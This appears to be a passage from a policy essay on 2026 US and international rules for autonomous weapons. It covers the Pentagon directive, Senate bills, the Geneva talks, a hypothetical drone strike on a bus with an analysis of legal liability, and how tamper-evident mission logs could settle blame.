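President Trump's June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Congress may know more than the public, because a 2023 law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

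Two documents give reason to expect looser rules. The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Defense Secretary Hegseth had written in a January AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report. But neither document says that the duties on stopping a weapon must be removed.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by June 26. Three were about preventing friendly fire, civilian deaths and enemy manipulation of autonomous weapons. He also asked whether allies had been told about such weapons on their territory, and who in the military was responsible for limiting the harm these weapons cause to civilians.

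His most original question was whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an enemy would deliberately cause an accident to get American forces expelled from an ally's country. An enemy might be able to cause such an accident by feeding a weapon one false position near a town, without taking control of it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that nobody has defined the directive's central phrase and that officials can rewrite the whole text without a vote in Congress. Officials can correct an internal policy quickly when the technology changes, but officials under pressure to field a weapon can also weaken the rule that delays it.

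### The bills of 2026

Several senators tried to put the rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its draft. Most of the framework came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons.

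The committee also took material from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, say he aims to keep people in authority over lethal force.

Two other U.S. Senate bills went further in places: Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (the HALO Act) and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

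| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft | HALO Act | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Procedures to deactivate functions | Methods to intervene or terminate | Procedures to terminate and disable all functions | Procedures to deactivate, override or terminate, and when to use them |
| If something goes wrong | End the attack or get operator input | Fail-safes that allow manual control | End the attack until the operator and commander have evaluated it | Fallback procedures |
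| Records | Auditable technology and data | Target selection data and logic | The same, plus what the operator did | Logs good enough for an investigation |
| Who answers | Personnel "remain responsible" | Commanders and operators have "ultimate human responsibility" | A named commander for each attack or class of attacks | Congress learns who the responsible people are |

The Senate committee's duties would be hard to apply to a weapon without a control link. A fail-safe that hands control to a person does not work if the radio has failed, and nobody can supervise a missile that has no receiver. Such a missile might comply if "termination" includes a timer, but if the word means a command from a person, the Pentagon would have to add a receiver or stop buying weapons of that kind.

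The committee's incident database would also record near misses, which are more common than deaths. If a fault causes 20 near misses for every fatal accident, engineers could find it long before anyone dies, provided crews report the near misses. But the Pentagon's test office, which would have to check that these weapons work safely, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Under the HALO Act bill, the named commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general in another country. That general would be easy to identify afterward but couldn't decide whether a particular vehicle was a bus. Naming the lowest-ranking officer with the power to launch the weapon and call it off would be more useful, because that officer could carry out the duty.

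Other parts of the bill are stronger. It would require the senior review even for defensive weapons if they can fire into densely populated areas. It would restore the lost-communications clause that the Pentagon deleted in 2023, and extend it to autonomous weapons. It would also let testers measure whether operators have enough time to use their judgment. That test should probably be compulsory, because an abort can fail if the operator decides too slowly, even when the equipment works.

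Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress 15 days before it first uses a category of high-risk AI in operations or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterward. It also calls for procedures that state when an operator must stop the weapon. An instruction such as "abort if the target's identity changes on the screen" gives a hesitant operator a reason to act, and an investigator can check the log against it.

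The House version would instead require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That includes software that suggests targets to people, which the Pentagon's directive covers only if it is part of a weapon.

#### The text of December 8

In the House of Representatives print of the negotiated defense bill, the procurement title includes standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and the research title includes autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Neither title has a section for the Senate's general duties on intervention, fail-safes and records.

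Their absence from those titles does not prove that negotiators dropped them, because the House Armed Services Committee had put its own update of autonomy policy much later in its draft, in section 1513. Whether the Senate's framework survived is unconfirmed. The bill was also not yet law, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released its own version.

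### The talks in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

The experts are working from a draft whose May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. It proposed limits on targets, duration and area, and mentioned mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. A drone with a timer and no radio could meet most of these terms. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has asked for more since 2021, including human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation".

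The United States proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. More than 120 countries, including Austria and Mexico, have supported a treaty.

China says it favors a ban, but its definition of the weapons to be banned is very narrow. In a 2018 paper it listed five features, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. A manufacturer could escape such a ban by adding an off switch, even one that an enemy could easily jam.

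Supporters of a treaty argue that governments can drop voluntary promises as soon as a war makes them inconvenient. The best counterargument is that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind countries that don't build these weapons. Decisions at the Geneva talks need consensus, so a single government can block a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, but the mine ban still led many other armies to destroy their stocks.

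Verification is also difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a supervised drone may differ from an unsupervised one by only a single software setting. They could test whether a sample drone obeys an abort command, but its owner could load different software the next day.

#### British and NATO policy

A 2022 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. The policy allows people to control a weapon through limits they set in advance, because requiring real-time supervision could make some defensive weapons too slow. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but the scope of that promise depends on what "fully" means.

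NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One, "governability", calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's. None of these policies sets a maximum time for an abort to take effect, so a crew's stop button could be lawful even if it usually worked too late.

### A worked example

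Suppose an army uses autonomous drones to attack armored vehicles. A contractor's engineer remotely updates the drones to help them recognize camouflaged vehicles. The update lowers the match score required for an attack from 90% to 75%, and nobody tells the crews.

A drone gives a bus a score of 78% and dives at it, 15 seconds from impact. The operator recognizes the bus after eight seconds and presses abort four seconds later. The order takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, which leaves 1.5 seconds before impact. The drone needs three seconds to turn away, so it hits the bus and kills 12 civilians.

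#### The operator

The operator has the strongest defense. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and the operator tried to do so within four seconds of recognizing the bus. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and the operator had neither. A military court could still punish an operator for neglecting the screen, but it would need evidence of neglect as well as a bad result.

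Yet the operator, as the last person able to stop the drone, is the easiest to blame for a change someone else made the day before. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

#### The commander

Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. A court must find that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The International Criminal Court applies this standard to military commanders. Britain has joined that court but the United States has not.

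Command responsibility fits this case badly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, the operator didn't, and the engineer may not be the commander's subordinate. A prosecutor would have to look at the commander's own decisions. The case would be much more serious against a commander who sent the drones over a town knowing that nobody had tested the new software than against one who didn't know about the update.

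The HALO Act would require each attack to have a named officer who is accountable "under applicable military and international laws." Investigators would know where to start, but the Act wouldn't change what those laws require for guilt.

#### The contractor

In an ordinary product liability case, injured people argue that a defect in a product hurt them. The people injured here would have a good argument, because the drone would have rejected the bus at the old setting.

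American military contractors have a special defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash because, his family argued, the escape hatch opened outward and the water held it shut. Under the court's test, a contractor escapes liability for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
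- the equipment matched them
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

If officials approved the new 75% threshold after seeing test results that included buses, the defense would probably protect the contractor. If the engineer made the change alone, the defense would probably fail on the first condition. It could also fail on the third if the contractor's tests had shown more false matches and the contractor had not told officials.

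The White House memorandum requires government approval for updates, which helps prevent secret or careless ones but may also protect a company from lawsuits over a bad one. The company would have this protection even if officials approved the update without looking closely, which would do little to keep the public safe.

Contractors have another defense when the harm happens in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the dead sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because US law bars claims arising from combat. American courts have since disagreed about how far this rule protects contractors who break the military's instructions.

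The European Union's new product liability law, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It can make a manufacturer liable for a defect introduced by an update the manufacturer controls. But a victim would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company, and might have to get evidence from an army that wants to keep it secret.

#### The AI developer

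The developer supplied the model that gave the bus a score of 78%. If the contractor chose the threshold, the developer can argue that its part worked as described, because a 78% score is a warning that the match may be wrong. That argument is weaker if the developer's documents recommended a 75% threshold or its engineers helped choose the setting.

The answer would be different if the developer had retrained the model and this had raised the bus's score from 40% to 95%, because the old threshold would not have saved anyone. Investigators therefore need to run both versions of the model on the same image before deciding which company caused the change.

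#### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a state whose army launches a drone can't avoid responsibility by blaming the contractor that supplied it. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the contractor's own acts also count as the state's if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If another government secretly ordered the contractor to send the drone an update, that government could be responsible too.

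Whether a tragic mistake breaks the laws of war depends mainly on whether the army took feasible precautions, such as testing the update and telling the crews about it. This army did neither, so the case against it looks fairly strong. If it broke the law, the state would owe reparation, though usually to another state, and individual victims would have trouble enforcing that duty.

A 2015 case suggests what would probably happen if nobody stopped an autonomous weapon in time. That October, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Hospital staff contacted the US military during the attack, but nobody called it off in time. US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the laws of war but said this was not a war crime, because they had not meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted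 none. It offered families $6,000 for each person killed.

One military controlled the crew, aircraft and weapons at Kunduz. If a contractor and an AI developer are also involved, each party can blame the other two.

### When an engineer becomes a target

Civilians are normally protected from attack, but they lose that protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance the Red Cross published in 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military, injure protected people or damage protected property. It must cause that harm in one step, or be an essential part of a specific operation that does. The person must also be acting to help one side against the other.

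| The engineer's work | Direct participation? |
|---|---|
| Building drones in a factory | No |
| Fixing a bug for the whole fleet | Usually not |
| Adding targets for a particular attack tomorrow | Probably |
| Redirecting a drone that is on its way to a target | Yes |
| Only sending a drone the order to abort | Probably not, because the order doesn't harm the enemy |

The engineer in the example updated the whole fleet a day before the attack with no particular target in mind. That is probably not direct participation under the Red Cross's test. It would be direct participation if the army had asked for the lower threshold so that the drones could attack a camouflaged column the next morning. The Pentagon does not accept all of the Red Cross's guidance and takes a broader view of direct participation, so it could classify some cases in the middle of the table differently.

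A civilian engineer who takes part directly in hostilities can be a lawful target, even at a desk far from the front. If captured, the engineer can be prosecuted for ordinary acts of war for which a soldier would have immunity, although direct participation isn't itself a war crime. The engineer may not realize that answering an urgent support call could create these risks. A contract could allow only uniformed staff to send commands to a weapon on a mission and limit the contractor's staff to advising them.

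A server that controls weapons during a battle can be a military target, even if its engineers remain protected from attack. If the server shares a building with a bank or a hospital's records, an attack on it could harm people who have no connection with the war.

### The logs that would settle it

Without records, the contractor in the example could blame the operator's slow reaction, and the army could blame the update. The table shows what investigators would need.

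| Question | Useful record | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the update change? | Old and new releases, with test results | Contractor |
| Who approved it? | An officer's signature on that exact release | Military |
| What was the drone running? | Software version and settings at launch | Ground station |
| Why did it attack the bus? | The image, match score and threshold | The drone, unless it sent them |
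| What did the operator know? | A recording of the screen | Ground station |
| When did the abort arrive? | The drone's receipt for the order | The drone, unless it sent one |

The most important records are on the drone, which is destroyed on impact, so the drone should transmit a short log as it flies. Ten 200-byte entries a second would use 16 kilobits a second, less than 2% of a one-megabit link. Images need more, but one still picture of the target would often be enough. Jamming could block the transmission, so a crash-resistant memory chip is a useful backup if someone can reach the wreck.

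The clocks also have to agree. In the example, the abort had to arrive at least three seconds before impact, but it arrived only 1.5 seconds before. If the ground station's clock were two seconds slow, its log would record the operator's button press two seconds too early. Investigators would then conclude that the order had arrived 3.5 seconds before impact and that the drone had failed to respond, so they would blame a nonexistent fault instead of the slow process.

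If the army and the contractor share the key used to create a drone's message authentication tags, the tag in the log won't show which of them sent an order, and each can accuse the other. Digital signatures are better evidence if each party has its own private key. Even then, someone may have stolen the key or borrowed a colleague's login, so investigators should also check who was present when the order was sent.

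Someone could also change the log afterward. To make this detectable, the computer can add to each entry a hash, a short number calculated from that entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry 2 = SHA-256(hash of entry 1 + entry 2)

Changing entry 1 changes its hash, which changes the hash of entry 2 and every later entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the army should send the latest one to an independent office every few minutes. The office could later confirm whether the entries up to that point had been changed. It wouldn't need to see any secret information, because the hash doesn't reveal what the entries contain.

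The HALO Act requires records detailed enough to review an attack afterward, but it sets no minimum time for keeping them. The contractor may also hold the old software release that investigators need for comparison. The military should store its own copy of every release before installing it, because a contractor facing a lawsuit has a reason to delay finding one.
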